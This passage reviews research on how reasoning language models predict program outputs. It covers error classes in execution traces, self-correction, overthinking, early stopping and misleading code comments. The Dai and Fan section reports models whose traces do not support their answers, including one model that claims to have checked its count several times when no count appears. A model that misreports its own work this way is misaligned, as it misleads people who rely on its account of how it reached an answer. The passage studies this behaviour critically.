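Of the models tested in CoRE, GPT-5, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5 reason by default. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude-3.7, Claude-4.5 and Qwen-3 can answer with or without a long trace, and Gao and colleagues do not specify which setting they used. Claude-3.7's output score rose from 12% to 56% when the prompt asked for step-by-step execution, which suggests that it wrote no trace under the direct prompt. DeepSeek-R1 and the later DeepSeek-V3.2 had similar probe scores, but comparing them can't show the effect of reinforcement learning for reasoning because both models went through it.

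Chen and colleagues' comparison of high and minimal reasoning can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning on the steps either, because both settings use a model that has already had that training. Over all four kinds of question, turning reasoning down or off cut accuracy from 74.8% to 25.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 63.8% to 8.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 39.4% to 6.3% for Qwen3.8-27B.

Gao and colleagues could have made a closer comparison between R1 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek built R1 by further training the base version of V3, mostly with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues used V3 to write some of the programs in CoRE, but they did not test it on output prediction or the probes. R1's traces are also readable, so researchers could compare the states that the two models write while predicting an output, instead of asking about those states separately.

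## Where failed execution traces first go wrong

When a model answers an output question wrongly, its trace usually has a first wrong step, and finding that step can show which parts of execution the model does unreliably. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) looked for it in the wrong answers of four reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and an OpenAI model.

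The study used 427 Python programs, 164 from the HumanEval+ benchmark and 263 from medium or hard problems in LiveCodeBench. Each program had 12 inputs. Five were regular inputs from the benchmarks' own tests, and five were edge inputs, which are valid but extreme, such as an empty string or the largest number the program allows. The last two were invalid, and the model had to recognise that the program would fail. For a function that measures how deeply brackets are nested, the regular inputs include short strings of brackets, one edge input has a hundred pairs in a row, and one invalid input leaves out the string.

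The models gave 20,496 answers, and 1,716 of them were wrong. The table shows how many answers each model got wrong, with the error rate in brackets.

| Model | Regular inputs | Edge inputs | Invalid inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model | 50 (2.3%) | 191 (8.9%) | 54 (6.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 121 (5.7%) | 190 (8.9%) | 93 (10.9%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 (7.4%) | 278 (13.0%) | 45 (5.3%) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 175 (8.2%) | 262 (12.3%) | 100 (11.7%) |

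Accuracy ranged from about 85% to 98% across combinations of model, benchmark and input type. Together, the models failed 921 times on edge inputs and 503 times on regular ones. The ratio was 1.5 for Claude and 3.8 for OpenAI's model, so Abdollahi and colleagues' statement that all the models fail roughly twice as often on edge inputs is true of the total but not of each model.

Abdollahi and colleagues call OpenAI's model o4-mini in some places and GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini in others. They almost certainly used o4-mini, because they say they chose only reasoning models, and GPT-4o is not one.

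They make a more important mistake about DeepSeek-R1 when they write that its training combined outcome rewards with process rewards, which score the steps. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks, including ones that score the process, because a model in training learns to exploit them. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) likewise say in the peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, that R1-Zero's reward placed no constraints on the reasoning itself. Two of the rewards for the later R1 did take its reasoning into account. One was the share of words in the intended language, and the other came from a model that checked the whole response for harmful content. Neither measured whether a step was correct, so R1's errors are those of a model trained without rewards for valid steps.

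### How the annotators located an error

Three researchers independently gave each failed answer two labels: the program statement where the model's account first departed from the real run, and why the reasoning as a whole failed, such as a contradiction between steps or an early miscalculation that the model carried forward. Three more researchers reviewed the labels, and the group settled disagreements by discussion. All six then grouped the failures by overall cause and refined the groups into nine classes.

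Locating the first error adds information that step accuracy doesn't give. In the faulty running sum from earlier (3, 5, 9, 11), three of the four states are wrong, but an annotator would mark only the addition at the second element, as a computation error, because the later additions are correct for the values they start from.

In 746 of 1,424 failures (52%) on regular and edge inputs, the first statement executed incorrectly was a basic one, such as an assignment or an arithmetic update. In another 143, it was a print statement, which only has to report a value.

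The annotators probably read written explanations, not raw reasoning traces. Abdollahi and colleagues prompted the models to set out their thinking and pay attention to control flow and how values pass between variables. They don't mention collecting the text that a reasoning model produces before its reply, which is readable in raw form only for DeepSeek-R1. The first error in an explanation may not be the error that produced the wrong answer.

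### Nine classes of error

The table adds up the four models' failures in each class.

| Class | Regular | Edge | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 191 | 479 | Gemini works out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8 |
| Indexing | 72 | 55 | Claude takes `range(-11, 0, -1)` to run from −11 up to −1, but it is empty |
| Misreported final output | 50 | 66 | Gemini reaches the correct "aaayyyaba" and then reports "aaayyyaab" |
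| Skipped statements | 59 | 54 | Gemini leaves out updates to a value inside a loop |
| Unchecked facts or logic | 36 | 63 | Claude gives 2639 as the largest prime factor of 13195, but 2639 is 7 × 13 × 29 |
| Misread input | 26 | 71 | A model mistakes the length of an input |
| Control flow | 35 | 54 | Gemini judges two different neighbouring characters to be equal |
| Built-in functions | 21 | 34 | Claude gives a wrong result for an MD5 hash |
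| Hallucination | 5 | 29 | Claude calculates part of a list and then invents the remaining large numbers |

These counts come to 1,400, which is 24 fewer than the number of wrong answers on regular and edge inputs. Abdollahi and colleagues do not explain the difference. Computation is the most common class, indexing is second, and control flow is seventh of the nine, although they name control flow and indexing as the most common after computation.

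Computation errors account for 48% of all the failures. They include faulty arithmetic, miscounted lists, and mistakes in rounding or converting to binary. Some are probably weak evidence of how well a model follows a program. In one, Gemini gave a decimal number with more digits than Python stores. Failing to compute an MD5 hash, which Abdollahi and colleagues put under built-in functions, is probably weak evidence too, because even a short text takes 64 steps of bit manipulation.

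Other errors do concern execution. The sum that Gemini got wrong is in a function that builds a sequence where some terms depend on earlier ones, so the incorrect 9 also made later terms wrong. The empty range error concerns whether a loop runs. Python counts down from −11 when the step is −1, so it can't reach 0 and never enters the loop. Abdollahi and colleagues list this as an indexing error, but it could as easily count as a control flow error or a mistake about a built-in function. The sizes of the smaller error categories depend on such choices.

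In the 116 cases of misreported output, the model carried out the steps correctly but gave the wrong answer at the end. If these failures are typical, an outcome reward would penalise correct execution in about one failed trace in twelve, as it did for the copying error in the earlier GRPO example.

Models trained specifically to write out program states seem to fail differently. *Debugging code world models* (2026) examines models that learn from recorded program runs and write a dense trace of the states, and it reports two main sources of failure. Some traces exceed the token budget, for instance when a program processes a long string one character at a time. Others contain wrong string values, even in short programs with few steps. String outputs accounted for most of the failures on CRUXEval. Part of the contrast with Abdollahi and colleagues' results must come from the test programs,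 since many CRUXEval functions manipulate strings. Abdollahi and colleagues also have no separate class for strings, so mistakes such as "aaayyyaab" are spread over several classes.

### Edge inputs mainly add computation errors

Computation errors were 2.5 times as common on edge inputs as on regular ones, while all other errors together were 1.4 times as common. Computation errors made up 288 of the 410 additional failures on edge inputs. OpenAI's model made 20 computation errors on regular inputs and 116 on edge inputs, which explains most of its unusually large increase in failures.

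Extreme inputs often mean large numbers or long strings, which are hard to handle even when the program is simple. On edge inputs, the models failed almost as often on the short HumanEval+ programs (10.6%) as on the harder LiveCodeBench ones (10.9%). Abdollahi and colleagues also compared the programs' cyclomatic complexity, a measure that rises with the number of branches and loops. It averaged 2.78 for programs with failures and 4.10 for programs without, and they conclude that reasoning models can struggle with seemingly simple code. These averages are doubtful because the paper's figures for HumanEval+ (3.1) and LiveCodeBench (5) imply an average of about 4.3 over all the programs, and the overall average should fall between those of the two groups.

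### Repairing a miscalculation

Abdollahi and colleagues then tested whether a tool could repair a random sample of 439 computation errors. For each wrong calculation, they wrote a short Python expression by hand and ran it. They gave the model the correct part of its own reasoning and the verified result, and asked it to continue to a new answer. The number of wrong answers fell from 439 to 181, a reduction of almost 59% (they report 58%). The reduction ranged from 55% to 63% across the four models.

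A person had already found the error, removed the reasoning that followed it and chosen the right calculation, so the experiment did not test a model that uses a calculator by itself. It also had no control in which the model continued from the same point without the verified result. Models vary from one attempt to the next, so some of the 258 repaired answers might have come out right anyway.

The 181 answers that stayed wrong had problems beyond the first wrong statement. Abdollahi and colleagues found that some models misused the corrected value, some had also mishandled a loop or a branch, and some made new mistakes after receiving it.

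### Small error rates over many steps

A model that is highly accurate on each step can still fail on long runs. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. The table below gives the results for several values.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

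When errors are rare, the chance of making at least one is close to the number of steps times the error rate per step. An input that makes a program run twice as long therefore nearly doubles the chance of failure, even if no step is harder. Longer runs could account for much of the increase in failures on edge inputs, but Abdollahi and colleagues do not report how many steps the programs took.

The formula gives the chance of a fully correct run. The chance of a correct answer can be higher, because a program can discard a wrong value, as in the largest-element function, and a model may notice a mistake and correct it.

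The assumption that errors are independent is the weaker one. On LiveCodeBench's regular inputs, DeepSeek-R1 gave 118 wrong answers out of 1,315. If every answer had had the same chance of being wrong, about 99 of the 263 programs would have had at least one failure among their five inputs. Only 62 did, so failures were concentrated in particular programs. The repair experiment also suggests that errors cluster. After the first error was repaired, 41% of the answers were still wrong, although the models' overall error rate on edge inputs was only 11%. Some programs evidently contain several steps that a given model is likely to get wrong, which an average accuracy per step doesn't show.

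### Whether the visible reasoning produced the answer

Abdollahi and colleagues labelled only wrong answers, so they can't say how often a correct answer rested on wrong steps. They justify this choice by assuming that a model's output follows directly from its reasoning, so an error in the output points to a flaw in the reasoning. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, found that this assumption often fails for a much simpler task.

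Dai and Fan show a model a sequence of one repeated item, usually the letter a separated by commas, and ask how many times it occurs. The task involves no code, and they tell the model to answer with a single integer and no explanation. The sequence starts at one item and grows by one each time. They estimate the length beyond which the model is wrong more often than right, which they call its counting capacity. Over 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. For 77 models that they could test with reasoning on and off, the median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens.

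To see why reasoning helped so little, they retrieved stored traces from 117 model configurations and used a language model with a fixed rubric to help classify all 697 that ended in a wrong answer. In 434 of them (62%), the answer could not be derived from the visible reasoning. In some, the model described a method without counting, in some the reasoning broke off or contradicted the answer, and in others the model named a number first and then claimed to confirm it. One model answered 36 for a sequence of 37 and wrote that it had checked several times, but its trace contained no count.

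Dai and Fan also sorted the 697 failures by what went wrong. In 247 traces, the model wrote the sequence out again or numbered the items, then counted its own copy, which did not match the original. In 151, it counted but made a mistake, often in the last incomplete group. In 195, it never settled on a number or never reported it. In the remaining 104, it gave an answer without any real work to support it.

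Correct answers could be just as unsupported by the trace. Of 80 correct answers beyond a model's capacity, 30 came from traces with no completed count. One model stopped counting at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was right.

For some models, providers supply only a summary of the reasoning, which could leave out the count that produced the answer. Dai and Fan acknowledge this and say their classification covers only what the traces display. The 62% figure is therefore an upper estimate of how often the models answered without using their reasoning when counting identical items.

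Most program execution is easier to write down than a count of identical letters, and Dai and Fan's control tasks are closer to program execution. One gives a starting number and a list of increments to apply in order, and another gives the rules of a four-state machine and a series of inputs. GPT-5.6 Terra, whose counting capacity is 115, found the correct running total 95% of the time on lists of up to 320 increments. If errors are independent and the lengths evenly spread, that implies an accuracy of about 99.97% per step. Dai and Fan attribute the difference to each increment being a distinct piece of text, so the model can write a total beside it and find its place again. In a row of identical letters, the model can't tell which one it has reached.

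Dai and Fan also found direct evidence that one model, Gemma-4-26b, relied on its trace. The model had to track objects through a written series of swaps, and they replaced part of its internal state with the state from a different series. Without reasoning, the edit shifted its answers towards the locations in the other series in 28% to 59% of questions, compared with 13% to 39% for a sham edit. With reasoning on, the model reread the swaps in its trace and undid the edit in 38 of 39 cases.

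A program can still require the difficult kind of counting. Abdollahi and colleagues' edge inputs include 100 opening brackets in a row and a list of 50 a's and 50 b's. Gemini counted 48 of each letter in that list. A model simulating a loop over such an input may update every variable correctly but run the loop the wrong number of times.

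## Self-correction and overthinking within a trace

A model that takes a wrong step while simulating a program may still notice the mistake before answering. Reasoning models often recheck what they have written, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check that again". This rechecking can be self-correction, where the model revises an earlier step within the same trace without outside feedback, or overthinking, where further reasoning adds length without improving the answer or makes the answer worse.

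### What rechecking does to a simulated run

Rechecking a step can correct an error or introduce one. The function that returns the largest element keeps the largest value so far in m, so for the list [3, 1, 4, 2] the true values of m are 3, 3, 4 and 4. A model might write 1 as the second value, then write that 1 is not greater than 3 and correct m to 3. Another might correctly write 4 as the third value, then wrongly write that it misread the comparison and change m back to 3, which makes its answer 3 instead of 4.

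Rechecking can also leave errors in a trace uncorrected. A model that wrote 3, 1, 4, 4 might look at the list again and correctly confirm that 4 is the largest number. But if it never returns to the second comparison, the false state remains in the trace. One of Dai and Fan's models claimed to have checked its count several times, although it had never counted.

Rechecking can help on hard programs and hurt on easy ones, because its net effect depends on how often the model is right beforehand. If a is the share of answers that are right before the recheck, r the share of wrong answers it repairs, and b the share of right answers it spoils, accuracy changes by (1 − a)r − ab. With hypothetical rates of r = 20% and b = 5%, a model that starts at 60% accuracy gains 5 percentage points, while one that starts at 94% loses 3.5. At 94% accuracy and the same repair rate, rechecking helps only if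 it spoils fewer than about 1.3% of the right answers.

### How to score a repaired trace

When a model revises a state, its trace contains more than one claim about the same point in the execution, so step accuracy depends on which claims are counted. An evaluator can count the first claim about each point, the last claim, or all of them. The table applies these three rules to traces that compute the running sum of [3, 1, 4, 2], which is 3, 4, 8, 10.

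| Trace | States written, in order | First claims | All claims | Last claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest element, error repaired at once | 3, 1, 3, 4, 4 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 4/4 |
| Running sum, error repaired at the end and later states redone | 3, 5, 9, 11, 4, 8, 10 | 1/4 | 4/7 | 4/4 |
| Running sum, only the second state and the total changed | 3, 5, 9, 11, 4, 10 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 |

The first claims show how reliably the model executes a line, and the last claims show which states its answer is based on. Under the definition of validity used here, it makes sense to judge a trace by its last claims, since those are the states the model did not later revise. The evaluator must still check all of them, as the bottom row shows. That model found its bad addition and subtracted 1 from the total, but it left the 9 in place, so the correct answer of 10 doesn't follow from the state before it.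 The last-claim score minus the first-claim score measures how rechecking changed the accuracy of the steps. It is negative when a model changes more states from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

The error counts in the previous section omit almost all repaired errors, because Abdollahi and colleagues labelled only wrong answers. If a model repaired its first error and then made another that led to a wrong answer, their location label would mark the repaired error.

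### Why an outcome reward may encourage rechecking

GRPO gives a repaired trace the same credit as a trace with no errors. Suppose a model writes four traces for the running sum. One has no errors, one makes the bad addition but repairs it after a recheck, and two make the bad addition and answer 11. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The advantages of the three traces with the bad addition sum to −1, so training discourages that addition. The only trace with a recheck has an advantage of +1, so training encourages rechecking.

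In the search for the largest element, all four answers could be 4 with or without a repair, so the recheck would not increase the reward. An outcome reward therefore trains a model to look for errors that change the answer, but not for other errors. It also does not penalize length unless the trace exceeds a limit, such as the 4,096 tokens in Tang and colleagues' training.

Guo and colleagues describe self-reflection and verification as behaviours that emerged in R1-Zero during reinforcement learning. Supervised training can evidently produce self-correction too, without an outcome reward. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) examined two versions of OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, after supervised training but before reinforcement learning. The version intended for reasoning corrected itself in 34.5% of its responses and the ordinary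 one in 1.0%. The two versions share a base model, so the supervised stage must account for the difference.

### Does self-correction go with correct answers?

Nyandwi and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones across 15 open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on six benchmarks of mathematics, logic, general knowledge and images. They used GPT-4o to label which of nine behaviours appeared in each of 15,282 responses. Reasoning models corrected themselves in roughly 21–55% of responses, compared with 3–15% for ordinary models. They also considered alternatives and expressed doubt far more often.

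To test whether these behaviours are associated with correct answers, Nyandwi and colleagues calculated lift, the accuracy of responses that show a behaviour minus the accuracy of those that don't. Lift is confounded by difficulty because models have more to correct on harder questions. To address this, the researchers also had Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times and compared responses to the same problem. The table gives the differences in percentage points for text-only models.

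| Behaviour | Lift, all text models | Same problem, Qwen3-4B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning | +79.6 | +30.5 |
| Self-correction | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Considering alternatives | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Expressing uncertainty | −13.9 | +0.6 |

Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning amplifies behaviours other than those most closely tied to correct answers. This conclusion is fair for expressions of doubt but less so for self-correction. In the comparison on the same problem, self-correction is almost as strongly associated with success as their preferred target, well-matched confidence.

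The confidence score is also suspect. GPT-4o saw the correct answer before it judged whether a response was too confident, so it may have marked some confident responses as overconfident because they were wrong. Responses it marked as well calibrated were correct 99.6% of the time, and the rest only 20.0%. With a gap that large, the score may partly measure correctness itself.

Self-correction helped most in responses that contained a failure. Among responses with at least one detected failure, such as an invalid inference or a skipped step, accuracy was 39 percentage points higher in those with self-correction. Nyandwi and colleagues argue that such recovery explains much of the gain from reasoning models. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, reasoning models reached the right answer in 40.8% of responses with a detected failure, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. On a set of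 logic questions, reasoning models did worse, at 11.1% compared with 24.5%.

Their recovery rate covers more than repairs. Their list of failures includes the lucky guess, which they define as a correct answer with wrong reasoning, so every lucky guess counts as a recovery. The trace 3, 1, 4, 4 would also count as a recovery. The 39-point difference is better evidence that models fix their own errors, but it comes from mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and the study includes no code.

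The lift from self-correction also shrank as models grew. Among Qwen models that answer mathematical questions about images, it fell from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion, though the largest reasoning model still corrected itself in 61.3% of responses. This would fit the arithmetic above, since a model that is usually right has few errors to correct.

### Confirming the answer without checking the steps

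Some rechecking only tests whether the final answer is right. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) gave models mathematics solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning, and asked them to grade each one from 0 to 3. Any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw. Each of the nine models, from OpenAI's o1 to GPT-6 Astra, solved at least 94.7% of the problems itself. But o1 caught only 25.2% of the flawed solutions, GPT-5 caught 51.6%, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, caught 83.4%. When the answer was also wrong, every model caught at least 97.4%.

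The models' reasoning, or the company-provided summaries of it, suggests why. On many solutions, the model solved the problem itself, saw that its answer matched the solution's, and then accepted the steps, sometimes inventing a justification for an odd step. Sun and colleagues sorted these behaviours with a language model, which agreed with their manual labels only 74% of the time.

Sun and colleagues ran a more direct test on four open models. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted, added 1 to the final answer and left the reasoning unchanged. The model then rejected between 50.5% and 87.3% of them, depending on the model. The flawed reasoning was the same both times, so the models had accepted it because the final answer was correct.

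The seriousness of the overlooked flaws is debatable. In one problem, a collector has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks, and the solution reaches 20 trucks by citing invented principles with grand names. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, which Sun and colleagues count as a failure. But the solution also mentions that 20 and its double add up to 60, which is some justification for the answer. All the models did poorly on solutions with a missing step, and the 195 people in a parallel study were also close to chance on those. Overall, people noticed 74.5% of the flawed solutions and solved 80.8% of the problems, a much smaller gap than most of the models showed.

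The flaws were missing premises, shuffled steps, missing steps and circular arguments. None was a plain miscalculation, so a wrong state in a code trace may be easier to spot. The models were also grading someone else's work instead of rechecking their own. If they checked a simulated run in the same way, by working out the answer again and comparing, they would catch the bad addition in the running sum, because the totals would differ. They would miss the false comparison in the search for the largest element, because both answers would be 4. Rechecking of this kind can raise final-answer accuracy while leaving in place the errors that don't change the final answer.

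Sun and colleagues suspect that outcome rewards cause the bias, but they did not test the effect of training. They also found similar failures in process reward models, which developers train to judge steps, so outcome rewards are unlikely to be the only cause.

### Do longer simulations cause errors?

*Playing Psychic* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that traces with more words and more step-by-step simulation were more likely to end in a wrong output. The study ran DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on CRUXEval and on harder versions in which one function's output becomes the next one's input. A language model labelled each part of a trace, for example as mental execution or analysis of the code, and a classifier was trained to predict from such features whether the output was correct. Mental execution and word count pushed the prediction towards failure, while analysis of the code pushed it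 towards success. Fang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overthinking on straightforward tasks.

We can learn little about the features from the classifier unless it predicts better than a simple guess. Most outputs were correct, so always predicting success would be right as often as the model was.

| Functions chained together | R1 correct | Classifier for R1 | QwQ correct | Classifier for QwQ |
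|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% | 88% | 82.6% | 89% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 75% | 74.5% | 77% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 73% | 72.4% | 74% |

For R1, the classifier was worse than that guess at every level. R1 failed on only about 47 of the 800 original questions, so the classifier had few failures to learn from. A version trained on all three levels still correctly identified none of R1's failures on single functions. The result for QwQ is more credible, particularly on single functions.

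Even a good classifier would not show that length causes errors, because harder programs need longer traces. With a constant error rate per step, a model would still fail more often on programs that take more steps, and cutting its traces short would make this worse. Errors could also lengthen traces, since a model that has made one may notice that something doesn't fit and simulate the loop again.

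Fang and colleagues tried an intervention, but it can't settle the question. They selected traces they knew were wrong and that had unusual features, then asked the model to try again with a prompt based on those features. R1 corrected 16 of 20 single functions but only 21 of 117 chains of two or three functions. A second attempt without that prompt might also have corrected some of these. The experiment also left out long traces that were already correct, and prompting the model to be brief might have made some of those wrong.

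Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, also link longer traces to bad reasoning. They collected 3,376 traces from a 2025 update of R1 and from an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate it. Of these, 755 came from output prediction and the rest from writing, debugging and translating code. The traces they classified as invalid were much longer than the valid ones. R1's invalid traces averaged 6,609 tokens, compared with 3,690 for its valid traces.

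In their study, a "valid" trace is one that is internally consistent and moves coherently towards a solution, which is not the same as reaching a correct result. Three language models judged the traces, and people decided the unclear cases. Nobody compared the program states claimed in the traces with a real run. The judges labelled about 15% of R1's traces invalid, while R1 got roughly 30% of the tasks wrong in separate runs. Even if every invalid trace led to a wrong result, about half of the wrong results would have come from traces labelled valid. The criteria also count unnecessary detours as a defect, which by definition made long traces more likely to be labelled invalid.

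In output prediction, Yin and colleagues found a difference between the traces that judges accepted and those they rejected that does not depend on length alone. Once the model had understood the task, accepted traces tended to alternate between verification and reflection. In rejected traces, reflection more often led the model to start over and reinterpret the program. This would suggest that checking states is more productive than reinterpreting the program. But none of their eight labels for parts of a trace is for executing a line, and they apparently labeled simulation as verification. We therefore can't tell from this pattern whether the model was running the program for the first time or checking an earlier run.

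### Experiments that change the length

To measure the effect of extra thinking, researchers have to vary its amount on the same programs. Yin and colleagues did this with 382 output questions from the CodeSense benchmark. A small program monitored the trace as the model wrote it and stopped the trace when it detected signs of unproductive reasoning, such as long exploration without verification. The model then had to answer from the partial trace. In another experiment, a prompt encouraged the patterns of valid traces and warned against those of invalid ones. The table shows accuracy, with average token counts in brackets.

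| Model | Stopped early | Normal | Guided prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 2025 update | – | 55.8% (1,700) | 58.4% (2,900) |
| 8-billion-parameter imitation of R1 | 40.6% (2,100) | 44.2% (3,400) | 49.7% (4,700) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.6% (850) | 56.8% (2,100) | 59.3% (2,800) |
| GLM-5.1 | 58.6% (520) | 59.8% (1,600) | 60.7% (1,500) |

Stopping early lowered accuracy for all three models, by between 1.2 and 5.2 points. The removed thinking was therefore useful on balance, even though the program had flagged it as unproductive. GLM-5.1 used over two thirds fewer tokens and lost only about five correct answers out of 382, which could be chance. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost about 20 correct answers with a 60% cut in tokens.

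With the guided prompt, by contrast, three models wrote between about a third and 70% more and gained 2.5 to 5.5 points, while GLM-5.1 gained slightly without writing more. The prompt changed what the models wrote as well as how much, so this result does not prove that length itself helps. But neither experiment supports the idea that reasoning models simulate programs for too long. Models also lost accuracy when Chen and colleagues turned reasoning down or off, which shows how much these tasks depend on having some room to reason.

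Stopping early has worked better elsewhere. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that interrupts a model at points such as the word "Wait", asks for a trial answer and ends the reasoning if the model is confident in it. The method shortened reasoning by 19% to 80% on average and raised accuracy by 0.3% to 5.0% on ten benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant drop in correctness in code generation and bug fixing when a model wrote its solution from only the first half of a stored trace.

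One likely reason for the difference is that a simulated run usually has no answer until it ends. A model solving an equation may find the solution early and spend the rest of its trace checking it. A model computing a running sum of 100 numbers has only a partial total after 50 of them. Cutting its trace there forces it to guess, while cutting after the last addition removes only the recheck. Yin and colleagues' rule is triggered by patterns in the text, whether or not the run has finished, which may be why it lowered accuracy.

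Another output-prediction experiment limits thinking but gives little evidence about how much thinking helps on a single question. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) gave four models 3,000 tokens for each set of CRUXEval questions. The models covered 49–60% of the 10-question sets (about five or six questions) but only 21–23% of the 20-question sets (between four and five). At both set sizes, they worked through the questions almost exactly in order and spent a similar number of tokens on each until they ran out. They also took almost no account of how many points a question was worth. Under a shared limit, a long recheck of one program can leave the model with too few tokens to attempt another.

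### Thinking after the answer

A model that keeps reasoning after it has found the answer may only waste tokens, or it may abandon the answer. Researchers have measured both effects, but in tasks other than code execution.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that, across five models and five benchmarks, 41–52% of reasoning tokens come after the first step at which a model's provisional answer matches its final one. This is best read as an upper estimate of waste, because it includes traces whose final answer was wrong, where further thinking could have helped, and traces that reached an answer, left it and came back. Some of the waste may also be unavoidable, since a model can't predict which of its rechecks will find nothing.

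Thinking that overturns a right answer appears to be much rarer. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on grade-school mathematics problems with different limits on thinking tokens, up to 512. The model solved 68.2% of the problems under at least one limit, but 65.2% with the full 512 tokens. The paper attributes the 3-point difference to the model revising correct intermediate answers when it thought for longer. The difference is about one in 23 of the problems that the model solved under any limit. Some of it may be luck, because the model had several chances to solve each problem.

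*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) cut finished traces short and asked for an answer from what was left. Keeping three quarters of the trace barely reduced accuracy, while keeping only the first quarter preserved nearly half of the correct answers. Some wrong answers became right as the traces got shorter, so in those cases the later reasoning had led the model to a wrong answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) cut the traces of six models step by step and found that how much a model overthinks also changes from one attempt to the next. A fixed limit would therefore let some traces run too long and cut others too early.

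None of these studies gives either rate for output prediction. Yin and colleagues report only the net effect, so stopping early could have saved a few answers even though DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 5.2 points overall. Code would be a good place to measure the two rates separately. An evaluator could ask for an answer at the end of the simulated run and again at the end of the trace, then compare both with the interpreter's output. Comparing the step accuracy of the first and last claims would show whether the recheck had also changed the states the model reported.

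In the extreme case, called reasoning collapse, a trace grows very long and repetitive and yields no reliable answer. Fang and colleagues give an example in which a model counts the elements of a list several times, expresses doubt about how far a loop runs, and then repeats the same two sentences about whether the code is correct until the trace ends. They saw this kind of repetition mainly when models had to fill in missing blocks of code in chained programs. An outcome reward does penalise this failure, because a trace without an answer receives no reward, and overlong responses became much rarer during Tang and colleagues' reinforcement learning.

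## Misleading comments, hints and clutter in the code

Much of a program's text has no effect on what the program returns. Python skips comments, and variables can be renamed without changing the output. People still depend on this text when they read unfamiliar code, and language models learn from code in which it is usually accurate. If someone makes the text false or meaningless, a model that executes the program step by step should still get the right output, but a model that guesses the output from what the program seems to be for may not.

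*CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 ordinary language models and three reasoning models on 1,279 questions, 800 from CRUXEval and 479 from LiveCodeBench. It perturbed each question by changing the program text without changing the correct answer. On average, the ordinary models' accuracy on output prediction fell by 23.2% when they answered directly and by 13.8% when they reasoned step by step.

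Those are relative falls. An earlier version of the paper, *CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025), gives its headline results in percentage points, with drops of over 14 points for changes to the code's structure and over 11 for false text. The headline figures differ mostly because of the units, since a model that falls from 60% to 46% loses 14 points, or 23% of its accuracy. The earlier version's relative averages, 23.2% and 13.7%, are almost the same as the published ones. The earlier version also breaks the results down by perturbation.

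### How the perturbations change a program

Lam and colleagues made a baseline version of each program by removing all comments and standardising the formatting. They then perturbed the baseline and ran the new version on the original input to confirm that it still worked.

The structural perturbation replaces names with placeholders such as `Var_1`, rewrites conditions in a more roundabout but equivalent form, and inserts code that does nothing. It might turn the function that returns the largest element of a list into the following code.

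```python
Var_1 = 7

def f_1():
    return f_1()

def f(Var_0):
    Var_1 = 0
    for Var_2 in Var_0:
        if not (Var_2 <= Var_1):
            Var_1 = Var_2
        if False:
            Var_1 = -1
    return Var_1
```

For [3, 1, 4, 2], this function still returns 4. A correct simulator should ignore the 7 in the first line, because the function creates its own variable with the same name. It should also ignore `f_1`, which would call itself forever but never runs, and the branch under `if False`. It does have to handle the rewritten comparison, but that only requires treating "not at most" as "greater than".

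The other perturbations add false text. These lines could go into the original function.

| Perturbation | Added line | What Python does with it |
|---|---|---|
| False comment | `# Returns the smallest element` | Skips it |
| False print statement | `print('Returns the smallest element')` | Displays the sentence and carries on |
| False hint | `# For this input, the function returns 3` | Skips it |

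A model that relied on either of the first two lines would answer 1, and one that relied on the hint would answer 3. Lam and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the false comments, print messages and hints. They kept only generic comments and messages that plainly contradict the code, and inserted them at eight kinds of places, including loops, conditions and return statements. The hints are meant to be believable. According to the conference slides, a hint keeps the type and structure of the true output, so the hint here is 3 when the true output is 4.

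Unlike a comment, the print statement runs. The perturbed program prints a sentence that the original did not, so the two programs are not strictly equivalent. But Lam and colleagues kept the original benchmarks' scoring, which counts only the function's return value. A correct simulator should therefore note that the line prints something, leave m unchanged and keep the printed text out of its answer. In StepCodeReasoner's format, by contrast, the model also had to predict the printed lines.

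### Ordinary models

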